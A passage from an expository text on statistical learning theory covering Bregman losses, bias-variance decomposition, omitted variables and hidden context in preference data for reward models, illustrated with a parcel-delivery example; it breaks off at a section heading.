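For a differentiable convex function φ, the Bregman divergence B(y, a) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a) is the height at y of the graph of φ above its tangent at a. A convex graph never drops below its tangents, so B is never negative. If φ(t) = t², then B(y, a) = y² − a² − 2a(y − a) = (y − a)², the squared error.

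To find the best prediction, average over Y at a fixed x, writing μ for μ(x):

E[B(Y, a)] = E[φ(Y)] − φ(a) − φ′(a)(μ − a)

At a = μ the last term disappears, leaving E[φ(Y)] − φ(μ). Subtracting one from the other gives

E[B(Y, a)] = E[B(Y, μ)] + B(μ, a)

So the mean is a best prediction for every φ, and the only one if φ is strictly convex (has no straight stretches) and the averages are finite. In *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss*, Dytso, Fauß and Poor (2020) call the identity behind this result the Pythagorean identity, since for φ(t) = t² it becomes the Pythagorean theorem for squared error.

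More surprisingly, the converse also holds under mild conditions, so no other losses make the mean a best prediction. Leonard Savage published a version of this result in 1971, and Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, proved one that also covers outputs with several components. Gneiting states the conditions for outputs that are single numbers. The loss must be zero for a perfect prediction and never negative. It must change continuously with the prediction, and so must its slope, except perhaps where the prediction equals the output. The mean must also be a best prediction for every distribution on a bounded range.

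The argument, which Gneiting credits to unpublished work by Osband in 1985, needs only outputs with two possible values. Let Y be u with probability p and v with probability 1 − p, and let m be the mean. Write D(y, a) for the slope of the loss as the prediction a changes. If m is the best prediction, the expected slope there is zero:

p · D(u, m) + (1 − p) · D(v, m) = 0

The definition of the mean gives a matching equation:

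p · (m − u) + (1 − p) · (m − v) = 0

Together they imply that D(u, m)/(m − u) = D(v, m)/(m − v). For any u below m and any v above it, some p makes m the mean, so this ratio is the same for all outputs and can be written as h(m). The slope of the loss must therefore be h(a)(a − y). Integrating it from a = y, where the loss is zero, gives the Bregman divergence whose φ has second derivative h.

If a loss in this family depends only on the size and sign of the error, h cannot vary with a, so φ is quadratic. Squared error is therefore the only member of the family, up to a constant multiple, that gives a one-hour error the same loss on a short trip as on a long one.

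The word "every" in the theorem's conditions matters. If the firm's delivery times were symmetric around their mean at every address, the median would equal the mean, and absolute error would lead to the same prediction as squared error. Absolute error is still not a counterexample to the theorem, because the two predictions differ when the distribution is skewed.

### Cross-entropy on yes-or-no outputs

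Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is another name for log loss. With labels 0 and 1 and a forecast q for the label 1, it is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0. To see that it belongs to the Bregman family, take

φ(t) = t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t), with φ′(t) = log t − log(1 − t)

and note that φ(0) = φ(1) = 0. For the label 1 the divergence is

B(1, q) = −φ(q) − (1 − q)(log q − log(1 − q)) = −log q

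because the terms in log(1 − q) cancel. The same steps give B(0, q) = −log(1 − q). The mean of a 0/1 label is the probability that it equals 1, so the best forecast under cross-entropy is P(Y = 1|x). If "out" counts as 1, that is 0.3 at the example address. Squared error on the same labels is the Brier score and has the same best forecast. Absolute error does not: it equals one minus the linear score, so its best forecast here is the false certainty of q = 0.

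Gneiting notes that the proper scoring rules for a yes-or-no output have the Bregman form, since the probability is a mean. Painsky and Wornell (2020) show in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* that, for two classes, the excess under any smooth, convex, proper loss is at most a constant times the excess log loss. For the Brier score the constant is one half. A forecast of 0.5 at the example address, for instance, has an excess log loss of 0.082 nats and an excess Brier score of 0.04. A classifier whose log loss is close to the minimum is therefore close to the minimum on those other losses too.

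Bregman losses share a best prediction, but like proper scoring rules they can rank imperfect predictions differently. Suppose the true means at two addresses are 1 hour and 10 hours. Model A predicts 2 and 10, and model B predicts 1 and 12. Their total excess squared errors are 1 and 4, so A is better. Now take φ(t) = −log t, which gives the loss y/a − log(y/a) − 1, known as QLIKE. The excesses are then 0.19 for A and 0.016 for B, so B is better, because QLIKE depends on the ratio of output to prediction and A's prediction for the first address is double the true mean. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes QLIKE as a regular choice for judging forecasts of financial variance. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) studies when one predictor beats another under every Bregman divergence. The choice of loss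 also affects training whenever the family of models is too simple to contain μ(x), because each loss then leads to a different approximation.

### Where the mean misleads

None of this shows that the mean is useful to know. Any loss for a summary can also score a full distribution by scoring only its summary, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) points out that the result is a proper scoring rule. But under squared error, every forecast with a mean of 2.5 hours gets the same expected score, including one that is certain of 2.5 hours.

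This problem is worst when the distribution has two separate peaks. At the example address the dry and rainy delivery times overlap, and 2.5 hours is an ordinary result. If the standard deviation were only 6 minutes in each kind of weather, the mean would still be 2.5 hours, but only about one parcel in 740 would take between 2.3 and 2.7 hours. A recipient who stays home within 15 minutes of the predicted time would catch 49% of parcels with a prediction of 2 hours and 0.6% with a prediction of 2.5. The mean would still be the right number for the manager who pays drivers by the hour, because means add up. A hundred such deliveries would take 250 hours on average, and multiplying either peak by 100 would not give that total.

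With heavy tails, expected squared error may not single out the mean. Suppose the probability that a delivery takes longer than t hours is 1/t^1.5 for every t above 1. The mean is 3 hours, but the variance is infinite, so every prediction has infinite expected squared error, and by that measure 3 hours is no better than 300. The mean is still the best prediction if we compare predictions by the expected difference between their squared errors, which is finite and favours a prediction of 3 over a prediction of 4 by 1. We can also single out the mean with a Bregman loss that grows more slowly, such as the one generated by φ(t) = |t|^1.2. Bogdan, Kutek and Pietruska-Pałuba (2024), in *Bregman Variation of Semimartingales*, prove that the conditional mean is optimal under any Bregman loss if the output has a finite mean. For a strictly convex φ, it is the only optimum if the lowest expected loss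 is finite.

If the probability of taking longer than t hours were 1/t, the mean would be infinite, and no choice of φ would help. The average of the firm's records would tend to keep climbing as more parcels arrived. The median would still be 2 hours. Ordinary absolute error would also have an infinite average, but the absolute error in the logarithm of the delivery time would have a finite one, and predicting the median would minimise it.

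The most common problem with predicting the mean is that costs are asymmetric. When an hour late costs nineteen times as much as an hour early, the best delivery time to promise at the original example address is the 95% quantile, 3.57 hours. If the firm promises the mean instead, 46% of parcels arrive late, and the expected cost is 5.4 times the cost of one early hour, compared with 1.3 times for the quantile. To predict the quantile, the firm would have to train with the pinball loss at τ = 0.95 or forecast the whole distribution.

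### Denoisers in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, depend on conditional means. Developers train a neural network to recover a clean image from a version with added noise. Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, so the output that minimises squared error is the average of all of them, weighted by their probability given the noisy image. Under heavy noise, that average is blurry.

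The models produce sharp images anyway because they don't stop at the first average. Suppose the data are delivery times of exactly 2 or 3 hours, equally often, and let z be a time with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s added. The conditional mean of the original time is

2 + 1 / (1 + exp(−(z − 2.5)/s²))

If z is 2.7 and the noise level s is 1, the conditional mean is 2.55, close to the useless overall mean. For the same z, it is 2.90 when s is 0.3 and 3.00 when s is 0.1. A diffusion model starts with heavy noise, moves slightly towards the conditional mean, recomputes the mean at a slightly lower noise level, and repeats this until the mean settles on one of the two peaks. A single conditional mean does not show the two peaks, but the conditional means at all noise levels together determine the whole distribution. *ItDPDM* (Bhattacharya, Gorle et al., 2025) builds on an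 exact version of this result for discrete data and Gaussian noise, in which the squared errors of the ideal denoiser, added up over all noise levels, give the probability of each data point.

Bregman divergences matter here because real sensors often have noise that is not Gaussian. *The Noise Plane* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion model that restores microscope and radar images, using squared error as the loss for Gaussian noise and other Bregman divergences for photon-count noise or radar speckle. The best output is always the conditional mean of the clean image, so the same update rule works for each type of noise. Each step takes a weighted average of the current image and the denoiser's prediction.

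Trained denoisers only approximate the conditional mean, and their samples can miss parts of the distribution. Bhattacharya and colleagues show a Gaussian diffusion model failing to reproduce the second peak in New York taxi data, which they attribute to converting whole-number data into continuous values. Their own model works with counts directly and uses a Bregman loss suited to them, but its denoiser is still trained to approximate a conditional mean.

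## How a model's shortfall divides into bias and variance

A fitted model's excess squared error at an input x, (ŷ(x) − μ(x))², depends on the data the firm trained on. Statisticians therefore average it over all the training sets the firm could have had. Part of the average comes from predictions that miss in the same direction every time, and the rest from predictions that change with the data.

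### The decomposition at one input

A learner is the procedure that turns a training set into a fitted model, including the model family, the loss and the settings. D is a training set of n independent draws from p(x, y), ŷ_D(x) is the prediction at x of the model fitted to D, and ȳ(x) is the average of ŷ_D(x) over training sets.

The derivation uses two averages. E_Y averages over the outputs of new cases with input x, which follow f(y|x). E_D averages over all training sets of size n and over any randomness in training, such as a neural network's random starting weights.

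Fix D first. The new case is independent of the training data, so the formula for the conditional mean applies:

E_Y[(Y − ŷ_D(x))²] = σ²(x) + (ŷ_D(x) − μ(x))²

Now average over D. Write ŷ_D(x) − μ(x) as (ŷ_D(x) − ȳ(x)) + (ȳ(x) − μ(x)) and square it. The cross term contains E_D[ŷ_D(x) − ȳ(x)], which is zero by the definition of ȳ(x), and therefore

E_D E_Y[(Y − ŷ_D(x))²] = σ²(x) + E_D[(ŷ_D(x) − ȳ(x))²] + (ȳ(x) − μ(x))²

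The middle term is the learner's variance and the last is the square of the learner's bias. Suppose that at the example address the average prediction is 2.7 hours and the predictions have a variance of 0.05 across training sets. The bias is 0.2 hours, so the expected squared error is

0.40 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.49

These numbers describe the learner, not the one model the firm trains. If the firm's data produce a model that predicts 2.5 hours, that model's expected squared error is 0.40, and if they produce one that predicts 2.9 hours, it is 0.56. If the firm could train on five independent data sets of the same size and average the five predictions, the variance would fall to 0.01 and the error to 0.45. Averaging more models would never bring the error below 0.44, because they all have the same bias.

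*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) matches σ²(x) to aleatoric uncertainty, the learner's variance to uncertainty from estimating with limited data, and the bias to uncertainty about the model family. *Position* splits the variance into a part from the choice of training set and a part from chance in the training procedure. A firm that retrains on the same 200 deliveries with new random weights would see only the second part.

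A learner can often reduce its error by accepting some bias. Suppose the firm has only four deliveries to the example address on file. Their average has no bias and a variance of 0.40/4 = 0.10, for a total error of 0.50. If the firm instead predicts the midpoint between this average and the citywide mean of 2.7 hours, the variance falls to 0.025. The average prediction becomes 2.6 hours, which adds a squared bias of 0.01, but the total error still falls to 0.435. Pulling estimates towards a default value is a form of regularisation.

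Textbooks often present the decomposition as a general trade-off in which more flexible models have less bias and more variance. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, who brought the decomposition into machine learning, said in 1992 that the trade-off held for neural networks as they grew. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) points out that the 1992 experiments did not support this claim, and reports that bias and variance can both fall as a network gets wider. The decomposition still holds in that case because it is an identity, whereas the trade-off is an observation about some learners and can fail for others.

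### Approximation error and estimation error

Learning theorists usually split the excess risk differently. They take the best member of the family, meaning the one with the lowest risk, as a halfway point between the fitted model and the Bayes-optimal predictor:

excess risk = (risk of fitted model − risk of best member) + (risk of best member − Bayes risk)

The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. If the firm fits straight lines to a curved relationship, the approximation error is the excess risk of the best line. This split works for every loss. When training does not find the model in the family with the lowest training loss, theorists add a third term, the optimisation error.

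Many authors treat the bias-variance split and the approximation-estimation split as the same thing. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) says that statisticians call the estimation error the variance and the approximation error the bias. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), however, calls the two pairs similar but not identical. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, worked out how they are related.

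The difference arises because bias measures how far the *average* prediction is from μ(x), and the average of many fitted models need not be the best member of the family or even belong to it.

Suppose the firm delivers equally often to three districts, with mean delivery times of 1 hour for the near one, 2 for the middle one and 3 for the far one. Its model family contains only "stumps", which split the distances at one point and predict one value on each side. Two stumps tie for best, one separating the near district from the other two and one separating the far district. With plenty of data, the firm always ends up with one of these, each half the time, depending on chance variation in the sample.

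| | Near | Middle | Far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Stump separating the near district | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | |
| Stump separating the far district | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | |
| Average prediction | 1.25 | 2 | 2.75 | |
| Squared bias | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.042 |
| Variance | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

Each stump has an excess risk of 0.167. Since the firm always fits a best member of its family, the estimation error is zero and the whole 0.167 is approximation error. But the learner's squared bias is only 0.042, because its average prediction has three levels, which no stump can have, and fits better than any stump. The remaining 0.125 is variance.

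Brown and Ali call the missing piece the estimation bias. It is the risk of the average predictor minus the risk of the best family member, so that, averaged over inputs,

squared bias = approximation error + estimation bias

For the stumps the estimation bias is 0.042 − 0.167 = −0.125. The estimation error cannot be negative on average, so the variance must be at least 0.125. In Brown and Ali's experiments with regression trees on synthetic data, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six while the approximation error stayed above zero. So a learner can have no bias even if its family does not contain the truth.

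The estimation bias can also be positive. When the firm pulls its four-delivery average towards 2.7 hours, the approximation error is zero because its family contains every possible number, including 2.5. The squared bias of 0.01 is therefore all estimation bias. *Position* argues that estimation bias deserves more attention in deep learning, because many neural networks are flexible enough to make the approximation error negligible, but regularisation and limited data still pull their predictions away from f(y|x). Bias therefore can't be equated with the wrong choice of family, although the matching by Gruber and colleagues suggests it can.

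For ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line, Brown and Ali show that the two splits give the same numbers, because the average fitted line is the best line. If the true relationship is curved and the inputs vary between training sets, this is only approximately true in small samples. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives a "bias" plus "variance" formula around the best model in the family, where the variance is the squared distance between the fitted and best models. The derivation assumes that the family extends a little way in both directions along the line from the best model to the fitted one, as linear families do. Stumps do not satisfy this assumption. The two best stumps have equal risk, even though the mean squared distance between them is 0.5.

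Physicists also split the shortfall around the best model in the family. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) separate training variability, data variability and misspecification, but they warn that this division is conceptual. A change in one part can affect another. For example, more data can make training more or less stable.

### Probability forecasts and other losses

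The derivation carries over to Bregman divergences, the losses whose best prediction is the mean. Averaging over Y leaves the excess B(μ, ŷ_D) at a given x. Now choose a central prediction c whose slope is the average slope, φ′(c) = E_D[φ′(ŷ_D)]. By the definition of B,

B(μ, ŷ_D) − B(c, ŷ_D) = φ(μ) − φ(c) − φ′(ŷ_D)(μ − c)

Averaging over D turns φ′(ŷ_D) into φ′(c), and the right side becomes B(μ, c). Hence

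E_D E_Y[B(Y, ŷ_D)] = E_Y[B(Y, μ)] + B(μ, c) + E_D[B(c, ŷ_D)]

The three terms are again noise, bias and variance. Pfau (2025) proves this for outputs with several components in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, a note that first appeared on Pfau's website in 2013.

For squared error the slope is 2t, so c is the ordinary average. For cross-entropy the slope is the log-odds, log t − log(1 − t), so c comes from averaging the log-odds. Suppose half of all training sets lead to a forecast of 0.2 for "out" at the example address and half to a forecast of 0.5. The odds are 1/4 and 1, whose geometric mean is 1/2, so the central forecast is 1/3 and not 0.35. In nats, the expected log loss is

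0.6109 (entropy) + 0.0025 (bias) + 0.0527 (variance) = 0.6661

which is also the average of the two forecasts' expected losses, 0.6390 and 0.6931. Almost all of the shortfall is variance.

The same pattern holds for forecasts of whole distributions. Write H(f) for the entropy that belongs to a strictly proper scoring rule and d for its divergence. Then

expected loss = H(f) + d(f, q̄) + E_D[d(q̄, q_D)]

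where q_D is the forecast trained on D and q̄ is the forecast with the lowest average divergence to the trained ones. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a version under mild conditions that also covers densities without a fixed parametric form. For log loss, q̄ is the geometric mean of the trained forecasts, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1.

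Zero-one loss has no such split. A split is clean if its variance term does not depend on the outputs. Heskes (2025) proves in *Bias-variance decompositions* that, among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, Bregman divergences and versions of them with transformed variables are the only ones with a clean split.

With classification error, variation across training sets hurts a learner that is usually right but helps one that is usually wrong. Suppose a learner answers "in" at the example address for 60% of training sets and "out" for the rest. Its average error rate is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, compared with 0.30 if it always answered "in". Now suppose another learner varies just as much but answers "out" 60% of the time. Its average error rate is 0.54, compared with 0.70 if it always answered "out".

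The meaning of "variance" also depends on what is averaged over. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies the log-loss split to AI models without retraining them, averaging instead over randomness in the prompts and in each model's sampled answers. Its main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that is variance.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a problem with this measure when each sample is a single answer. The geometric mean of such samples puts nearly all its probability on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias vanishes and all the error counts as variance. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time, with its wrong answers spread among several options, would both score about 1. *The Hot Mess of AI* divides the total variance over all questions by the total error, which gives little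 weight to questions that a model rarely misses. But a model whose most common answer was correct on every question would still score about 1 overall, however rarely it erred.

### When the family does not contain the truth

A model is misspecified if no member of its family equals f(y|x). Suppose the firm fits such a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the member that makes the observed outputs most probable. This is the same as minimising the average log loss on the training set.

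As the training set grows, the average log loss of each model in the family approaches its expected log loss, which is the conditional entropy plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from f(y|x), averaged over inputs. The entropy is the same for every model, so the fitted model approaches the one with the smallest divergence, which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler projection of f onto the family. Gruber and colleagues set out the argument, which requires some regularity conditions and a fixed number of parameters, smaller than the number of cases, but does not require the family to contain f(y|x).

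In the earlier variant of the example, the distribution for the address has two narrow peaks, at 2 and 3 hours. The closest normal distribution the firm could fit has the true mean, 2.5, and the true variance, 0.26. Its expected log loss is 0.75 nats, compared with −0.19 for the true distribution. (Log loss can be negative for continuous outputs because a density can exceed 1.) The gap of 0.94 nats would remain however many deliveries the firm recorded, but a mixture of two normal distributions could close it.

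The projection also depends on how common each input is. A firm that fits a straight line to a curved relationship will get a different line if it starts delivering mostly to distant addresses, even if f(y|x) stays the same at every distance. The projection does not shift in this way when the family contains f(y|x).

### What AIC can rank

The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is a popular way to choose between fitted models. For a model with p parameters,

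AIC = 2 × (total log loss on the training set) + 2p

Training fits the parameters partly to chance patterns in the data, which makes the training loss too low. The term 2p corrects for this only approximately, because its derivation assumes a model close to the truth.

Suppose the firm fits two models to 1,000 deliveries. Model A has 3 parameters and an average training loss of 0.800 nats, and model B has 10 parameters and an average of 0.790. Their AICs are 1,606 and 1,600, so B is better. Dividing each AIC by 2,000 gives an estimate of the model's log loss on a new delivery, 0.803 for A and 0.800 for B.

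Each of these estimates is the sum of the conditional entropy and the model's divergence from f(y|x), and the entropy cancels when the firm compares the models. The firm can therefore use AIC to estimate that B is closer to f(y|x) by 0.003 nats, but not to estimate how far B is from it, because that distance depends on the entropy, which Gruber and colleagues call "inestimable". B is almost perfect if the entropy is 0.799, but if it is −0.19, as at the address with two peaks, both models are poor and the choice between them hardly matters.

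Gressmann and colleagues warn that choosing models by AIC can lead to overfitting, and they recommend comparing log losses on data kept out of training. These losses don't need AIC's 2p correction, but they still include the entropy.

### Why prediction intervals do not split

Variances add, which makes it tempting to think of the uncertainty in a forecast as an aleatoric amount plus an epistemic amount. Gruber and colleagues show that this fails even for linear regression with the correct family. The textbook prediction interval for a new case with inputs x₀ is

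x₀′β̂ ± t · σ̂ · √(1 + x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀)

where β̂ holds the fitted coefficients, X the training inputs, σ̂ the estimated standard deviation of the output around the line, and t a multiplier that sets the coverage. Under the root, the 1 stands for the spread of the output and the other term for the uncertainty of the fitted line.

In the simplest case, the firm predicts the average of eight past deliveries to one address, and the second term under the root is 1/8. Suppose the times are normally distributed and σ̂ equals the true value, 0.63 hours. For a 90% interval, t is 1.89, and the interval extends 1.27 hours on either side of the prediction. It would extend 1.20 hours with only the 1 under the root, and 0.42 hours with only the 1/8. These add up to 1.62 hours, more than 1.27, because the interval adds the two terms before taking the square root.

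The squares of the widths add up here, as the variances do in the decomposition. But even the 1.20 is not purely aleatoric. A forecaster who knew the true distribution would need only 1.04 hours on either side. The rest comes from having to estimate σ from eight deliveries, which makes t larger. Another eight deliveries would also give a different σ̂, which multiplies both terms. The two kinds of uncertainty are distinct concepts, but this formula does not have a separate number for each.

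### Why real data do not reveal the bias

The decomposition at the example address was easy to calculate because μ(x) and σ²(x) were given, but with real data both are unknown. Gruber and colleagues quote James and others, who write in a widely used textbook that one generally cannot compute the bias or variance of a learning method from real data.

Variance is easier to estimate than bias. A firm with 2,000 deliveries can divide them into ten sets of 200, train a model on each and measure how much the predictions differ. *Position* uses disjoint subsets this way on real data sets. However, this method estimates the variance for training sets of 200, and a model trained on all 2,000 will usually have lower variance.

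Suppose the firm finds a variance of 0.05 and, on new deliveries to the example address, an average squared error of 0.49. Subtracting the variance leaves 0.44, which is σ²(x) plus the squared bias. This is consistent with noise of 0.40 and a bias of 0.2 hours, which adds 0.04 when squared, or with noise of 0.44 and no bias. A better learner could remove the 0.04 in the first case but could not reduce the 0.44 in the second.

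Simulations avoid the problem because the researcher chooses the true distribution. *Position* uses a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end and has noisy outputs at the other, and trains models from 10 random starts on each of 20 simulated data sets. For real classification data, James and others have tried to estimate the noise first and then work out the remaining terms. Any mistake in the noise estimate carries over to the bias estimate. If the firm estimated σ²(x) as 0.43 instead of 0.40, it would estimate its squared bias as 0.01 instead of 0.04.

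## Inputs that were never recorded

Each choice of inputs has its own conditional distribution and its own Bayes risk. The 0.40 that no learner can remove at the example address is therefore a limit only for a firm that records distance and no other input.

In statistics, an omitted variable is one that affects the output but is missing from the inputs. Black-and-white photographs leave out colour, and a fitness tracker may log someone's pulse but not that they have a fever.

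### Averaging over what is missing

Let Z be the unrecorded variable, here the weather. Among cases with input x, let p(z|x) be the share in which Z takes the value z. The probability that z and y occur together is p(z|x) · f(y|x,z), and adding this up over all values of z gives

f(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) · f(y|x,z)

The same weights apply to the means, so μ(x) is the average of μ(x,z), the mean output among cases that share both x and z.

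The weights can depend on x, in which case part of the change in the conditional mean with x is due to Z. Suppose it rains on 20% of days at a near address and on 80% of days at a far one in the hills. A delivery to the near address takes 2 hours in dry weather and 3 in rain, and a delivery to the far one takes 2.2 hours in dry weather and 3.2 in rain. The conditional means are 2.2 and 3.0 hours, which are the right forecasts for a firm that knows only the distance. But distance accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.8 hours between them, so a new depot close to the far address would save 12 minutes per parcel rather than 48.

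### How the variance splits

Define bias(x,z) = μ(x,z) − μ(x), the amount by which the average case with weather z exceeds the forecast for x. (The learner's bias has the opposite sign convention, prediction minus truth.) The formula for the squared error of an arbitrary prediction also holds within one kind of weather. For the prediction μ(x) it gives

E[(Y − μ(x))² | x, z] = Var(Y|x,z) + bias(x,z)²

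Averaging over z turns the left side into σ²(x), so

σ²(x) = E[Var(Y|x,Z)] + E[bias(x,Z)²]

where both averages are over Z at the fixed x. This is the law of total variance. At the example address the expected squared error is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 in dry weather and 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 in rain. The average is 0.40, and the two terms are the familiar 0.15 and 0.25. A firm that records the weather can get down to 0.15. Whether the other 0.25 was ever "really" aleatoric depends on which inputs one takes as given.

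The biases are −0.5 hours in dry weather and +0.5 in rain, and they average to zero because μ(x) is the average of the μ(x,z). The forecast of 2.5 hours is therefore right on average for the address, but off by an average of half an hour in either kind of weather. More delivery records would not remove these biases.

The errors also cancel much less when many parcels share the same weather. Suppose the firm makes a hundred such deliveries in one day. If each parcel had its own independent weather, the total time would have a variance of 100 × 0.40 = 40 and a standard deviation of about 6 hours. If they all share one day's weather, the variance is 100 × 0.15 + 100² × 0.25 = 2,515 and the standard deviation is about 50 hours. The forecast for each parcel is the same in both cases, but a manager who treats the parcels as independent will badly underestimate how much the daily total varies.

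### Intervals that fail on some days

At the example address, the overall variance of 0.40 is larger than the variance in either kind of weather. If delivery times are normal within each kind, the middle 90% of all deliveries take between 1.59 and 3.57 hours, a range of nearly 2 hours. A firm that knew the weather could cover 90% of deliveries with a range of only 1.04 hours on dry days and 1.47 on rainy ones. The wide interval also covers about 90% of parcels in each kind of weather, but nearly all the misses on dry days are early parcels and nearly all those on rainy days are late ones.

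Gruber and colleagues show that a missing input can make forecasts overconfident for some cases, as well as too cautious for others. Suppose rain made delivery times less predictable but no longer on average, so that the mean was 2.5 hours in all weather and the variance was 0.1 on dry days and 0.2 on rainy ones. The bias is then zero and the pooled variance is 0.15. A normal 90% interval using the pooled variance extends 0.64 hours on either side of the mean. It covers about 96% of parcels on dry days and 85% on rainy ones. Overall coverage is still about 90%, so checking all parcels together would not reveal the problem.

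At least one value of Z always has a variance no larger than the pooled variance. A value's variance is larger than the pooled variance only if it exceeds the average variance by more than the average squared bias. With variances of 0.1 and 0.2, the larger exceeds the average by 0.05, so the pooled variance understates the spread on rainy days if rain slows deliveries by less than about 27 minutes.

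An input that changes only the variance of the outcome doesn't reduce squared error, so a firm that selects inputs by squared error would drop the weather in this second example, even if the data included it. Under log loss, knowing the weather would reduce the loss by about 0.03 nats per parcel.

### Why yes-or-no outputs are different

With a yes-or-no output, Z cannot change the variance without also changing the mean. If the recipient is out with probability p, the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so p determines both.

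Suppose the recipient works from home on half of all days, which the firm cannot know, and is out with probability 0.1 on those days and 0.5 on the others. As with the two addresses in the calibration example, the overall probability is 0.3, and the variance of 0.21 splits into an average variance of 0.17 and an average squared bias of 0.04. An unrecorded variable can change the variance only by changing p, which creates a bias. A change in p also changes the variance, unless the two probabilities add up to 1, such as 0.2 and 0.8, which both have a variance of 0.16.

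The firm's records cannot show how the 0.21 divides. The recipient might be out with probability 0.3 every day, which would make the whole 0.21 variance within each kind of day, or a fixed schedule might settle every absence in advance, which would make it all squared bias. If the firm knows nothing that tells the days apart, it would see absences on 30% of days in both cases. Delivery times can at least give a hint, because two separate peaks in their distribution suggest that an input is missing.

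### What another input can do

Recording Z never raises the Bayes risk, since the firm can always ignore it. Write R(x, z, a) for the expected loss of action a when the input is x and the unrecorded variable is z. Then

E[min over a of R(x, Z, a)] ≤ min over a of E[R(x, Z, a)]

Under squared error, recording the missing input lowers the best achievable loss by exactly the average squared bias. Under other losses, an informative input may not lower it at all. Learning which days the recipient works from home would improve the firm's best achievable Brier score but not its lowest achievable error rate, because "in" is at least as likely as "out" on both kinds of day.

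A trained model can do worse with an extra input, because it has more to estimate. Suppose deliveries take 2.4 hours on average in the morning and 2.6 in the afternoon, with a variance of 0.39 in each half of the day. Recording the time of day lowers the Bayes risk from 0.40 to 0.39. If the firm has eight past deliveries, four from each half, predicting their overall average gives an expected squared error of 0.40 + 0.39/8 = 0.449, while using a separate average for each half gives 0.39 + 0.39/4 = 0.488. The separate averages have the lower expected error only above 39 deliveries. The weather has a much larger effect, so using it would lower the expected error with just two past deliveries from each kind of day.

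### Hidden context in preference data

Companies often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict their choices from the text, x, by giving each answer a score. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The raters' choices also depend on who they are and what they were asked to look for, but these variables usually go unrecorded. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) named such variables hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

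Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to a fifth of users and −1 point to everyone else. If users gave numerical ratings and the company fitted them with squared error, the model would learn the average rating, +1.2, and would favour mentioning the grant. If users only choose between an answer with the information and one without, 80% choose the one without, and the reward model learns to prefer it. The 80% is the correct conditional probability for that comparison, but it doesn't measure how much each person cares.

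Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons of all pairs of answers, each pair equally often, ranks the answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats an alternative. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

They then tested the effect on a public data set in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both together, using data that did not show which aim applied to which comparison. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

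| Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both, aim unrecorded | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a second kind of model, which predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score. r² is the variance of the means divided by the total variance, as in the law of total variance with the text as Z. The fall to 0.53 shows that the models capture the mixture of aims without being given that information. But 1 − r² reflects more than hidden context, because ordinary inconsistency lowers r² even when all the raters share one aim.

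The predicted spread was also useful. When the researchers scored answers by the lowest 1% of the predicted distribution, one version of the model rated the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. When they used the average instead, the same version rated the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of cases, more often than the ordinary model did.

Choices alone cannot determine the scale of a model's predicted means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the predicted probability of each choice the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this problem by adding coarse quality labels, such as good, normal and bad.

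### When the score depends on the sampling

A regression that lacks an input still learns the right average for x, but a reward model trained without the rater as an input may learn a ranking that depends on how often each answer appears in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three answers and two equally common types of user. One type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. Suppose the first two answers appear equally often in the data. Even with unlimited data, training ranks the second answer top if the third makes up 2% of the answers, but ranks the first answer top if the third makes up 4%.

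Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that even if each person fits this assumption, the group as a whole may not. When it doesn't, the model family is misspecified, and the best set of scores depends on how common each comparison is, just as the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on where the data points lie.

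### Different raters or inconsistent ones

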